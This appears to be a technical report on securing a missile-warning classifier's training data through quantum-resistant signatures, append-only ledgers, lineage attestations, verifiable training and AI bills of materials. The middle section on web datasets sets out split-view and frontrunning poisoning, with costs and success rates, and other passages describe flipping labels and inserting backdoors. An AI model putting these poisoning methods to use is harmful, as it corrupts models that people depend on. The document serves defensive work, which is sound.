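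Signatures from individual annotators are still useful because the custodian's signature on the root does not identify who decided that an event was sun glint. An annotator can sign a whole batch by building a small tree over the labels from one shift and signing its root. At 200 records per batch, the 50,000 real records need 250 signatures, which take up about 1.2 megabytes. The custodian adds one more signature for the finished dataset.

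### Which signature algorithm

Most digital signatures today rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind both and let its owner forge signatures. No such computer is publicly known to exist, and NSA acknowledges that experts disagree widely about when one might be built.

IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that someone with a quantum computer could impersonate any signer whose public key people still trust. This differs from the danger usually discussed for encryption, where an enemy records secret messages now to decrypt them later. Impersonation is a practical concern for missile warning because real launches are scarce, so a track recorded in 2026 may still be in the training set in 2050. If only an elliptic-curve signature protects the track, someone could by then replace it and sign the replacement in the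 original analyst's name.

The cyber agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures and cite two NIST standards. FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, whose security rests on a problem about mathematical lattices, and FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, which is built from hash functions. Of these, the missile-warning programme can use only ML-DSA. The NSA decides which algorithms protect US national security systems and lists them in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, now version 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). It approves ML-DSA for every kind of signature, but only with the ML-DSA-87 parameters, and says that SLH-DSA "is not approved for any use" in these systems. Slides by Stern (2026) give the same list, with no major revisions expected during the transition.

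Oddly, the NSA co-wrote guidance citing a standard that it does not let its own systems use. This is probably because the guidance also addresses companies, civilian agencies and allies, whom CNSA 2.0 does not bind. The exclusion does not imply that SLH-DSA is weak. In *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*, a public forum post, Preuß Mattsson interprets the suite as an attempt to approve as few algorithms as possible. This fits the NSA's own explanation that each additional algorithm generally makes it harder for systems to work together.

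CNSA 2.0 also includes two hash-based signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, but the NSA approves them only for software and firmware. The programme could sign its training code with LMS but would need ML-DSA-87 for the dataset. A signer using LMS or XMSS must also track which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one weakens security.

The NSA does not currently allow HashML-DSA, the version of ML-DSA in NIST's standard that hashes data before signing it, so a developer should sign the root and header with ordinary ML-DSA-87. A developer can easily choose the wrong variant because HashML-DSA looks suited to a dataset whose root is already a hash, and some libraries offer both. *nrfxlib API 3.3.99*, the documentation for a library from the chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, lists a function that checks a signature on a message next to one that takes a hash, apparently for HashML-DSA.

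The commercial satellite company in the example probably does not run a national security system, so it could lawfully sign its deliveries with SLH-DSA. But the NSA does not normally allow commercial products that use algorithms outside its approved set, including SLH-DSA, to protect national security systems. The simplest solution is to specify ML-DSA-87 in the contract. Otherwise the programme can check the supplier's signature outside the protected system and sign the data again on arrival.

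From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 unless the rules provide an exception. Equipment that cannot support it must be phased out by the end of 2030, and the new algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, an article by atsec, a firm that evaluates commercial security products, the scheme for those evaluations will stop accepting products without full CNSA 2.0 support on 1 January 2028. A buyer in 2027 may therefore find evaluated products that do not meet the rule for new purchases, and should ask specifically about ML-DSA-87.

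### Keys, timestamps and isolated networks

A signature is only as trustworthy as the control over its private key. Each annotator should have her own key, because a shared team key would show only that someone on the team had signed. The allied country, the data supplier and the simulator contractor should each sign what they deliver, and the contractor should also sign the simulator's configuration file. A custodian who does not assemble the dataset should sign the final root. The training job needs only public keys. If it also held a private key, anyone who broke into it could alter the data and sign the result.

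A hardware security module stores a private key and computes signatures internally, so the key never leaves the device. NSA recommends one for LMS and XMSS, whose signers must not reuse one-time keys, and it is a sensible precaution for a dataset key too. The device prevents an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the connected computer can still send it data to sign. The custodian should therefore have to approve each signature in person, and the device should log it.

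Cryptographers have also developed threshold signatures, in which several people each hold part of a key and must cooperate to sign. The NSA says that no threshold signature solution is generally approved for national security systems. Two custodians can get much the same effect if each signs the same root with an ordinary ML-DSA-87 key and the training software requires both signatures.

Users rely on certificates to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted authority, that a key belongs to a particular person. The cyber agencies encourage organisations to use such authorities. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out rules for certificates on national security systems that use the new algorithms. It also covers revocation lists, in which the authority names certificates that people should no longer trust,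 for example because someone has stolen the key.

When a signing key is revoked, the programme has to decide which older signatures to trust. Suppose an annotator signs 3,000 labels over two years, and an intruder steals her key on 1 March. The intruder can sign a false label and date it to the previous summer. If the date comes only from the signer's computer, nobody can tell this label from the genuine ones, and the programme would have to review all 3,000. A trusted timestamp solves most of this problem. When the annotator signs a batch, a separate authority adds the time and signs the combination. The programme can then keep labels timestamped before the theft and review only later ones. The authority receives a hash, so it never sees the classified record. Its signature has to be quantum-resistant too, or a future forger could backdate the timestamp.

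Classified training often takes place on networks with no internet connection. Verification works well there because the software needs only the data, the manifest, the signature, the timestamp and the certificates. Checking for revoked certificates is harder because the software cannot contact the certificate authority. Someone has to bring in an updated revocation list, and if they do this weekly, the network may accept a stolen key for up to seven days after its certificate is revoked. A training run planned for months can easily wait for a new list.

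Moving files onto such a network can also change their hashes. Filters at the boundary often rewrite files to remove hidden code, and a rewritten file no longer matches the supplier's manifest. The programme can check the original files before filtering, then sign the filtered files as a new version with a link to the original manifest.

### Tools for signing models and data

The software closest to this procedure was written for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a signing format in which a manifest lists every file with its hash and a single signature covers the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so users do not have to repackage the data. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the accompanying tool, shows that a user can sign or verify a model with a single command. NVIDIA uses the format to sign every version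 of the models it hosts in its own catalogue.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes four ways to sign with OpenSSF's tool: a bare key, a certificate issued by the signer, a certificate from an authority, and Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. Many organisations discourage self-issued certificates. The public Sigstore service is unsuitable for a classified network because it needs an internet connection and records signatures in a public log. OpenSSF says its format also works with a private Sigstore installation or an organisation's own certificate authority, so an isolated network can use either.

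Support for datasets is less mature. OpenSSF named dataset signatures as a next step when it launched the tool. A conference talk listed by SciPy (2025) then proposed recording models, datasets and related files in a single manifest, so that users could identify every model trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

The missile-warning programme could use the format now, with some changes. Published examples use SHA-256, but the programme needs SHA-384 and ML-DSA-87. The format also hashes whole files, so if all 200,000 labels are in one spreadsheet, changing a single label makes the check fail without showing which one changed. The programme could keep each record in its own file, or add a manifest of individual records and sign that too.

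### How hashes protect web datasets

Datasets collected from the web show most clearly why hashing is needed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large image datasets whose maintainers distribute only lists of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training a model on one of these datasets downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer first saw them. If a domain has expired in the meantime, someone else can buy it and replace the images, and the download software will pair the new images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different data.

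At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The table in Carlini and colleagues' paper, which includes newer datasets, gives somewhat lower figures. The researchers bought several expired domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

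They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions, so they looked for captions that already named the class they wanted and replaced the corresponding images with poisoned ones on their own computers. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, a newly trained model misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to get an image flagged as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

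Their other attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article shortly before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to reduce this considerably. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

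A hash stops split-view poisoning but not frontrunning. If the maintainer publishes each image's hash with its address, the download software can discard any image that has changed. With frontrunning, the false text is already there when Wikipedia takes the snapshot, so the hash matches the false version. Wikipedia can counter this by copying articles in a random order, or by delaying the snapshot's release while editors correct it. On English Wikipedia, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers reverse from 50% to 90%.

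After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but users have to switch it on. Three of the datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

A military archive can also have both weaknesses. Suppose the programme keeps only a catalogue of the ally's 8,500 records and fetches the data from the ally's server before each training run. Anyone who controls that server can serve one track to the annotators and another to the training job, and a hash taken at labelling time would expose the switch. If the service exports its own archive on the first of every month, an administrator could change some labels the day before and restore them the day after. The export would contain the false labels, with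 valid hashes.

### How hashing and signing fail in practice

Developers sometimes hash only part of a dataset. LAION at first released hashes of the web addresses and captions in its largest collection, which did not protect the images. Military developers are more likely to hash the data and omit the labels, because engineers often keep sensor data in large, rarely changed files and labels in a separate table that annotators update every day. If they hash only the sensor files, someone can flip the labels on all 40 launches of a new missile and the check will still pass.

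Users may also skip the check. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them, and one of those two scripts required a separate command to do so. The missile-warning programme should build the check into the training software and prevent it from starting without a valid signature.

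Another mistake is to store an unsigned manifest beside the data. An intruder who can change a record can normally change the manifest too, and can recompute the hash so that everything matches again. Signing the manifest prevents this unless the intruder also has the signing key. The intruder could still delete the manifest or replace it with an older signed one. Keeping the latest signed root on a separate system, under a different administrator, makes both changes detectable, as does an append-only ledger.

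False alarms are probably the most common problem. Carlini and colleagues compared an image dataset from 2018 with the images found at the same web addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the others, apparently with no ill intent. A check that rejects these 1.8 million mostly harmless images would remove a large part of the dataset, and staff who see such failures every day will be tempted to turn the check off.

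Some developers instead use perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly. These reduce false alarms, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that keeps the same perceptual hash, and clean-label poisoning relies on such small changes. A programme that controls its own archive can do better by keeping the original files and never overwriting them. An engineer who converts a track to a new format stores the result as a new version and signs it. Lossless compression needs no new hash of the data, because the software can decompress the file and check the original bytes.

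A stolen key is more serious than a failed check, because everything the thief signs will pass. The programme can limit the damage by giving each key a narrow purpose. If the training software accepts the simulator contractor's key only for simulated records, a thief cannot use it to relabel a real launch. Certificates that expire after a year also limit how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft.

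Automatic signing can cause similar harm without any theft. To save time, an administrator might configure a server to sign every file in an incoming folder at midnight. The signature then shows only that the file was in the folder at midnight, but an engineer who sees "signature valid" a year later may assume that someone inspected it. An intruder doesn't need a key, only permission to copy a file into the folder. If the programme wants a machine to sign arrivals, it should use one key that means "received" and another, held by a person, that means "approved for training". The training software should accept only files signed with the second key.

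## Recording lineage from sensor to trained model

A lineage record has an entry for each step between the sensor and the trained model. An engineer can use it to check which satellite detected an event labeled "launch", who chose the label, and whether an earlier analyst had chosen a different one. A signed manifest identifies the records in a dataset but does not include this history.

### What a lineage record holds

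*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for describing lineage. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

An entity's aspects are fixed, so a corrected file counts as a new entity and the old one remains in the history. This is useful in the case of the missile that an analyst mistook for sun glint. Suppose a radar track later reveals the error and a second analyst corrects the label. The table shows the event's lineage, with invented dates and the first four characters of each file's hash.

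| Date | Activity | Used | Produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | Reception | Satellite signal | Sensor file a41f | Ground station software |
| 14 March 2024 | Track building | Sensor file a41f, calibration file 0c9d | Track 7c02 | Tracking software |
| 14 March 2024 | Labelling | Track 7c02, instructions b810 | Label "not a launch" 19be | Duty analyst |
| 9 April 2026 | Relabelling | Track 7c02, label 19be, radar track d5f1, instructions 62aa | Label "launch" 5d83 | Second analyst |
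| 20 April 2026 | Cropping | Sensor file a41f, track 7c02, script f37e | Cropped frames e6a0 | Data engineer |
| 4 May 2026 | Assembly | Cropped frames e6a0, label 5d83 | Training item 3b77 | Dataset engineer |

The record lists the labelling instructions as inputs because W3C's provenance vocabulary treats a plan, meaning a set of intended steps, as an entity with its own history. If a supervisor has tampered with the instructions, investigators can find the new wording, its author, and every label that relied on it. The vocabulary also covers delegation, so if the second analyst works for a labelling contractor, the record should name both her and the company.

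A list of inputs doesn't show which ones mattered. The standard gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The second analyst may likewise have opened a weather report and found it irrelevant. She should state that the radar track changed her mind, so that her colleagues know to recheck this label if the track turns out to be misdated.

PROV-DM defines a vocabulary for provenance records but leaves it to users to secure them. If the programme kept the table above in an ordinary database, an administrator could rewrite any row.

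### Linking the steps with signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that a named step produced certain outputs from certain inputs. Software developers already have formats for this, such as in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, builds on in-toto's format. An early draft of SLSA's build format put the hashes of a step's outputs in a field named "subject" and those of its inputs in "resolvedDependencies". Other fields recorded which platform ran the step and when the step started and finished.

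The hashes link the attestations into a chain. To check training item 3b77, software finds the attestation that lists 3b77 as an output and reads its inputs, e6a0 and 5d83. It then finds the attestations that list those two files as outputs, and continues back to the sensor file. At each step it verifies the signature and checks that the signer had permission to do that job. With in-toto, a pipeline's owner can specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one, so the software would reject a label signed with the cropping server's key.

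*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel framework for recording a model's whole history, adds another link by including the hash of each input's attestation in the output's attestation. The extra hash can distinguish between histories that end in identical files, such as when an engineer could have produced the same cropped frames with the approved script or by hand.

The programme can sign once per run of a script, with one Merkle root for all the inputs and another for all the outputs. As with the dataset itself, it does not have to sign every record separately.

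A gap is easiest to see when a file has no recorded origin. Suppose someone edits the cropped frames on 25 April, and their hash changes from e6a0 to 91c3. The assembly attestation then lists 91c3 as an input, but no attestation lists it as an output. SLSA cites a similar real case, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage where customers of Codecov, a software-testing company, downloaded its product. Provenance data would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. Many gaps will have innocent causes, such as a server that crashed before it could sign. Whatever the cause, the programme can go back to the last file with a complete history and repeat the step.

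An undeclared input leaves no visible gap in the lineage record. Under a preview copy of the specification, SLSA users are to list inputs "if known". If the cropping script also reads a brightness table from a shared drive and nobody lists it, the chain looks complete even though an outsider could have edited the table. The programme can prevent this by running each step in an environment where the software can open only the declared files.

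A compromised platform can sign a valid attestation for a false output. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders on the company's build platform added malicious code during each build. The higher SLSA levels require stronger protection for such platforms. A dataset programme can also check deterministic steps such as cropping, though not human judgements, by having a second server under a different administrator repeat them on the same inputs and compare the hashes.

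The chain also depends on suppliers. SLSA doesn't address producers who deliberately ship something malicious, and a product's SLSA level doesn't indicate the level of its components. A working draft from SLSA includes an attestation for each item that an organisation ingests, and this attestation can refer to the supplier's provenance data. The missile-warning programme could sign an attestation for the ally's 8,500 records when they arrive and refer in it to the ally's account of how it built and labelled the tracks. If the ally supplies no such account, the chain starts on the day of delivery.

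### Keeping the history in an append-only ledger

Someone could still delete or replace an attestation, but the append-only ledger that the cyber agencies recommend would expose this. Guidance from ASD's ACSC calls for a new entry for every lasting change, so the corrected label and the cropped frames each get one. A random flip applied during training and then discarded does not need an entry, but the training log should include the augmentation code's version and random seed. If the ledger holds only hashes and attestations, with the data stored elsewhere, the programme can delete an old file without removing the evidence that it existed.

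A ledger of this kind is usually a Merkle tree that grows as the operator adds entries. The operator regularly signs and publishes the latest root. Readers then rely on two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. It works like the ally's check of a single record in a dataset. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Take a ledger that grows from four entries to eight. The reader has kept the old root, which covers entries 1 to 4, and the operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root:

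new root = H(old root, hash of entries 5–8)

If the operator had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the values would not match. The proof needs more hashes when the old size is not a power of two, but never more than about log₂ n + 1 for a ledger of n entries.

These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two ledgers. For example, the two could share their first four entries but differ in entry 5, which contains true labels for the 40 launches of the new missile in one ledger and false labels in the other. The operator shows the auditor the true ledger and gives the training job the false one. Every inclusion and consistency proof that either receives will verify, because each ledger is valid by itself. The fraud would be discovered only if someone compared the two roots, and there may be no reason to do so.

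Independent witnesses perform that comparison routinely. A witness is an organisation that stores the last root it saw and signs a new root only after checking that it extends the stored one. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures required depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. With three witnesses and two required signatures, a single corrupt witness can enable a fraud by signing one version with the second witness and the other version with the third. With four witnesses and three required signatures, any two groups of three share at least two members. If only one witness is corrupt, at least one of the shared members is honest, so the operator cannot get both versions signed. In general, with n witnesses, k required signatures and f corrupt witnesses, 2k must be greater than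 n + f to prevent this fraud. Having four witnesses also lets the ledger keep running when one is offline.

For missile warning, the witnesses might be the ally, the department's testing office, the simulator contractor and an inspector general. They should not all report to the same commander. They would need only roots and proofs, which contain no sensor data, and they could run their servers on the classified network. Spoczynski and colleagues do not use witnesses. They extend Rekor, the ledger software from the Sigstore project, and assume that the ledger's operator is trustworthy, which is a large assumption for a military programme worried about insiders.

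### Content Credentials for imagery

Images often travel without the database that describes them. Content Credentials, which use the C2PA format, attach signed metadata to the image file itself. The metadata can give the image's origin, any edits, and the tools used to make them. If the commercial supplier in the example attached credentials to its satellite images, the programme would receive part of their lineage with each delivery and could copy it into the ledger.

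Spoczynski and colleagues chose the same format for datasets and models because it is easy to extend. But they found poor support for automated use with models, so they had to write their own library of about 2,300 lines.

These credentials have the same limits as other signatures. According to earlier guidance that ASD's ACSC quotes, their metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true", though it gives context that helps establish authenticity. A missing credential is also hard to interpret because many image tools remove metadata. The programme would have to require credentials in the supplier's contract before treating their absence as suspicious.

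### Simulated records, old archives and classified sources

The 150,000 simulated records have no sensor file, so their lineage begins with the simulator. The lineage record should include the simulator's version, its complete settings, and the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random choices. With these, and the same software libraries and type of processor, an inspector can run the simulator again and get identical files. Without the seed, the inspector would get files that only resemble the originals, and could not tell a small alteration from ordinary random variation.

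Rerunning only a sample is a weak test for targeted tampering. If someone had altered 1% of the simulated records, an inspector who regenerated 300 records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. If the attacker had altered only 40 records, the chance would fall to about 8%. Regenerating every record is better when computing time allows. But if the settings file gives the wrong plume brightness, every rerun will reproduce the mistake. Someone who knows the missile has to review the settings, and the lineage should name that person.

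Old archives have a different problem, because nobody recorded their history at the time. If the programme first signs its archive in 2027, the signature shows that the records have not changed since then, but not whether a record of a 1998 launch was altered in the preceding 29 years. Nearly all 2,000 real launches would predate the first signature, so the labels with the most influence on the model would have the weakest lineage.

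Engineers should record the date of signing and state that the earlier history is unknown, rather than fill in a plausible one. Independent evidence may let them vouch for the record from an earlier date. For example, if a backup tape has been in a locked store under separate control since 2009, a matching copy of the record on that tape suggests that nobody has altered the record since then. The ally may also hold its own copy of some tracks. Where the copies disagree, an analyst has to decide which is right and record that decision as a new entry.

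Data may lose its history when it moves between classification levels. The corrected label in the example is based on a radar track. If the radar's coverage is more highly classified than the infrared archive, the releasing officer may remove the reference to the track before the label moves to the lower network. Engineers there would see the label change from "not a launch" to "launch" with no evidence, just as they would if an insider had falsified the label.

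One solution is to keep the full lineage on the higher network and put its hash in the lower ledger, along with a statement signed by the releasing officer. As with the record hashes, the programme should add a secret random value before hashing to prevent guessing. An inspector cleared for both networks can later compare the full record with the hash, while everyone else has to trust the officer. A separate problem arises if analysts correct a label on the higher network and nobody sends the change down, because the same event will then have different labels in two training sets.

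### Linking a model to its dataset

Even a perfect dataset history does not show that a particular model was trained on that dataset. A trainer could load the approved files, pass every check, and then train on other data.

The simplest evidence of how a model was trained is a signed training log. The training platform signs an attestation that lists the dataset's root, the training code, the settings and the random seed as inputs, and the hash of the finished model as the output. This catches mistakes, such as an engineer loading last year's dataset, and identifies who is responsible. But a dishonest platform administrator can sign a false log.

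Attested hardware makes such a lie harder to tell. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot easily read or alter. The processor hashes the running software and signs the result with a protected key, so an outsider can verify that the approved training code ran. The joint guidance also recommends secure enclaves for processing data. In preliminary tests of Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on attested hardware.

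The protection was incomplete because much of training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), for which support was still limited. It also did not cover physical attacks or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A foreign intelligence service might attempt both, although guards at a military data centre would make physical attacks harder. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that an attacker who extracts the attestation key from a single GPU can defeat the whole scheme.

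Alternatively, someone other than the trainer could check the computation itself by retraining the model on the signed dataset and comparing the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reject this for large models because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. Their objection hardly applies to a missile-warning classifier, which is small enough that a second training run would probably be feasible.

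Two honest training runs can produce different models, because computers round the results of arithmetic and different types of GPU add numbers in different orders. The tiny differences grow during training. An auditor who accepts any model within a tolerance wide enough for rounding errors might also miss the effect of 40 flipped labels. With one type of GPU, developers can force the software to behave identically each time. For different types, Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute at higher precision, round the intermediate results, and log the direction of rounding in doubtful cases. An auditor who followed the log got exactly the same model on three types of GPU. If the final hashes differ, the trainer and auditor can search their saved checkpoints for the first step at which their results differ.

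Choi and colleagues instead designed a proof of training data for runs that are too expensive to repeat. The trainer hands over the dataset, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well. For record d and checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen records − loss on d,

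where loss is the size of the model's error. M should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on d. If it does not, the trainer probably skipped the record or invented the checkpoint. The trainer also has to derive the random seed from the hashes of all the records. Changing one bit of one record would therefore change the order in which the model sees all of them, which prevents the trainer from looking for a false dataset that fits the finished model.

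These tests take little compute because the verifier samples only about 1% of the data, but a sample that small would probably contain none of the 40 launches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data and cannot detect inserted backdoors. They tested it only on language models and suggest that it may need changes for models trained repeatedly on a small dataset, as a missile-warning classifier would be.

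Later work relies more on replaying randomly chosen training steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data at every step, and replay 1% of the steps. (Their "witness" is a certificate for the training run, unrelated to a ledger's witnesses.) They report that this detects added data, which the memorisation test misses.

In the missile-warning example, with 256 records per step, the 40 launches would fall into about 39 steps on each pass through the dataset. If a trainer secretly flipped those labels, replaying 1% of the steps would have about a 32% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹) of catching at least one altered step. After ten passes, the chance rises to 98%. The practical version depends on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot modify or imitate. That may be reasonable for academic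 leaderboards, but a state would have far more resources to reverse-engineer the program.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested models closer in size to a simple classifier. Their verifier trains a reference model, compares its statistics with those of the submitted run, and repeats some segments from saved checkpoints. They found that repeating segments could expose a fabricated run that copied genuine figures, which comparing statistics alone could not do. The method rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. It also required more computation than training the model again, so a programme that can reproduce its runs exactly has little reason to use it.

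Zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest guarantee. The trainer produces a proof that the training followed the stated procedure on the stated data, and the verifier can check it without seeing the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Still, *zkDL* (2023) reports practical speeds for a modest network.

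| Method | Extra cost | Largest model in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware and signed records (Spoczynski and colleagues) | Under 8% more training time | Language models of about 2 billion parameters |
| Exact rerun with a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | At least one more training run, at higher precision | 117 million parameters |
| Memorisation and seed tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of the training computation, before any segments are rerun | 124 million parameters |
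| Replay of 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters |
| Reference run and spot checks (Nguyen and colleagues) | 1.5 to 2.3 training runs | 500,000 parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*zkDL*) | Under one second per step of 64 records | 10 million parameters |

At one second per step, proving one pass through the 200,000 records would take about 52 minutes, and fifty passes would take 43 hours. Proving time depends heavily on the type of network, though. Srivastava and colleagues cite a different system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step of 16 images for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, one pass would take more than six months.

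Within one armed force, an inspector with the right clearance can rerun the training, so there is little need for a proof that hides the data. But the allied country may want assurance that the model learned from its 500 launches as agreed, and the programme cannot show it the other records. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof for language models that needs less computation and ties a model's response to an authorised dataset without proving the whole training run. The ally would learn less from this proof, since it does not cover whether the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

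## Listing datasets in a bill of materials

A full lineage record is too long, and often too sensitive, to give to every office that uses a model. A bill of materials is much shorter because it lists only the components. If each model's bill of materials includes its datasets, an office that hears of a corrupted dataset can search the lists for models trained on it.

### From software to data

Software companies adopted these lists first. A typical program includes many libraries written by other people, and a flaw in one can affect every program that contains it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) gives each component's name, version and producer, and shows which components contain which others. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs instead of inspecting every program it runs. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*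 (2026), a law firm's client note, traces American policy on SBOMs to an executive order of May 2021. The Commerce Department published the first list of minimum contents two months later.

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) would not list the datasets. Two missile-warning classifiers can have identical code and libraries and still behave differently because developers trained one on false labels. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI is software, so SBOMs should include models and the data they depend on. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) quotes that argument in its case for an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), which covers a system's models, datasets and software. A data bill of materials covers only the datasets.

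A bill of materials lists what went into a model, while a lineage record shows what people did to the data and in what order. For the missile that an analyst mistook for sun glint, the bill of materials would list the training set and its four sources, but not the correction a second analyst made to the label in April 2026 after seeing a radar track. Most proposals for AI-BOMs blur this distinction by including a field for provenance. The simplest way to fill that field is to enter a short description and the hash of the full lineage record, which an inspector with the right clearance can request.

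### The US Army's proposal and retreat

The US Army tried to make contractors supply such a list as part of Project Linchpin, its programme for a shared pipeline to develop AI for intelligence, cyber and electronic-warfare sensors. Army slides from April 2024 describe the project's vision as delivering trusted AI to Army programmes (US Army, 2024). Young Bang, the deputy head of Army acquisition, suggested the AI-BOM at a conference in early 2023. That August he called it "critical" and asked industry to comment, according to Demarest, then a reporter at the defence outlet C4ISRNET. Bang wanted to reduce the ways an enemy could attack the Army's algorithms. He told companies that the Army did not want their intellectual property and would not reverse-engineer their products.

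The Army then asked companies how to automate such a list. The security firm Trail of Bits summarized its reply in *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, which describes the three parts the Army had in mind. The first was an SBOM for the software used to build and validate the model, the second described the model itself (including its architecture, training data, settings and intended use), and the third covered the lineage and pedigree of the data. For the missile-warning classifier, the third part would have traced all four sources, including the commercial supplier's satellite tracks.

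Companies objected that the list would expose their intellectual property. A developer's choice of data and training settings can be a large part of what it sells, and competitors could copy those choices from the list. On 22 April 2024 Bang announced that the Army would ask instead for an "AI summary card", which he compared to a baseball card. He told reporters it would be less detailed and less threatening to industry, as Breaking Defense's *'AI-BOM' bombs* reported. According to Demarest's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler 'baseball cards'*, the card would hold some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use.

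At the same briefing, Bharat Patel, who led Linchpin, said the Army needed to know how the original model was trained, who had touched it, and whether anyone could have poisoned it. A card limited to statistics and intended use would include none of this information. An office also could not use the card to look up a corrupted dataset unless the Army required it to list the datasets' identifiers.

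The Army planned to make up for the missing detail by checking for poisoned data itself. It would first clean up its own data under common standards. It would then bring companies' algorithms into an environment it controlled, test them, and retrain them on military data where necessary. Breaking Defense reported that Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat had won contracts worth at most $2 million combined to develop tools for vetting AI. Bang argued that poisoned data is easier to keep out of an environment the government owns.

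This is true of the data the Army adds, but a commercial model arrives already trained and may have been poisoned before the Army had any control over it. Breaking Defense's story page *Project Linchpin* quotes Jennifer Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, as calling every commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today". If she is even partly right, the Army stopped asking about the data that worried it most.

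The AI-BOM does not seem to have returned as a contract requirement. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army would probably rename the project and fold it into its next-generation network. A month later, *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) still listed software bills of materials and data lineage tracking among the project's security measures. Neither report indicates that contractors must list their training datasets.

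The Army may also find it hard to produce such lists for its own data, because an office cannot fill in a dataset's provenance if nobody recorded it. Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security & Defence that Army sensor data has historically been siloed, unlabelled or "dirty".

### What Trail of Bits found missing

Trail of Bits supported the AI-BOM but objected to the Army's design because a list is static and cannot capture everything that happens during training. For instance, an attacker who controls the order in which a model sees its training records may be able to poison it without changing any of them, so the records and their hashes would look normal. The proof of training data designed by Choi and colleagues addresses this by deriving the order from the records' hashes.

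The firm also wanted the list to cover the labels, the labelling procedure, the steps that transform the data, and the security settings of the data pipeline. It asked for a list of specialised hardware too, because graphics processors have their own flaws.

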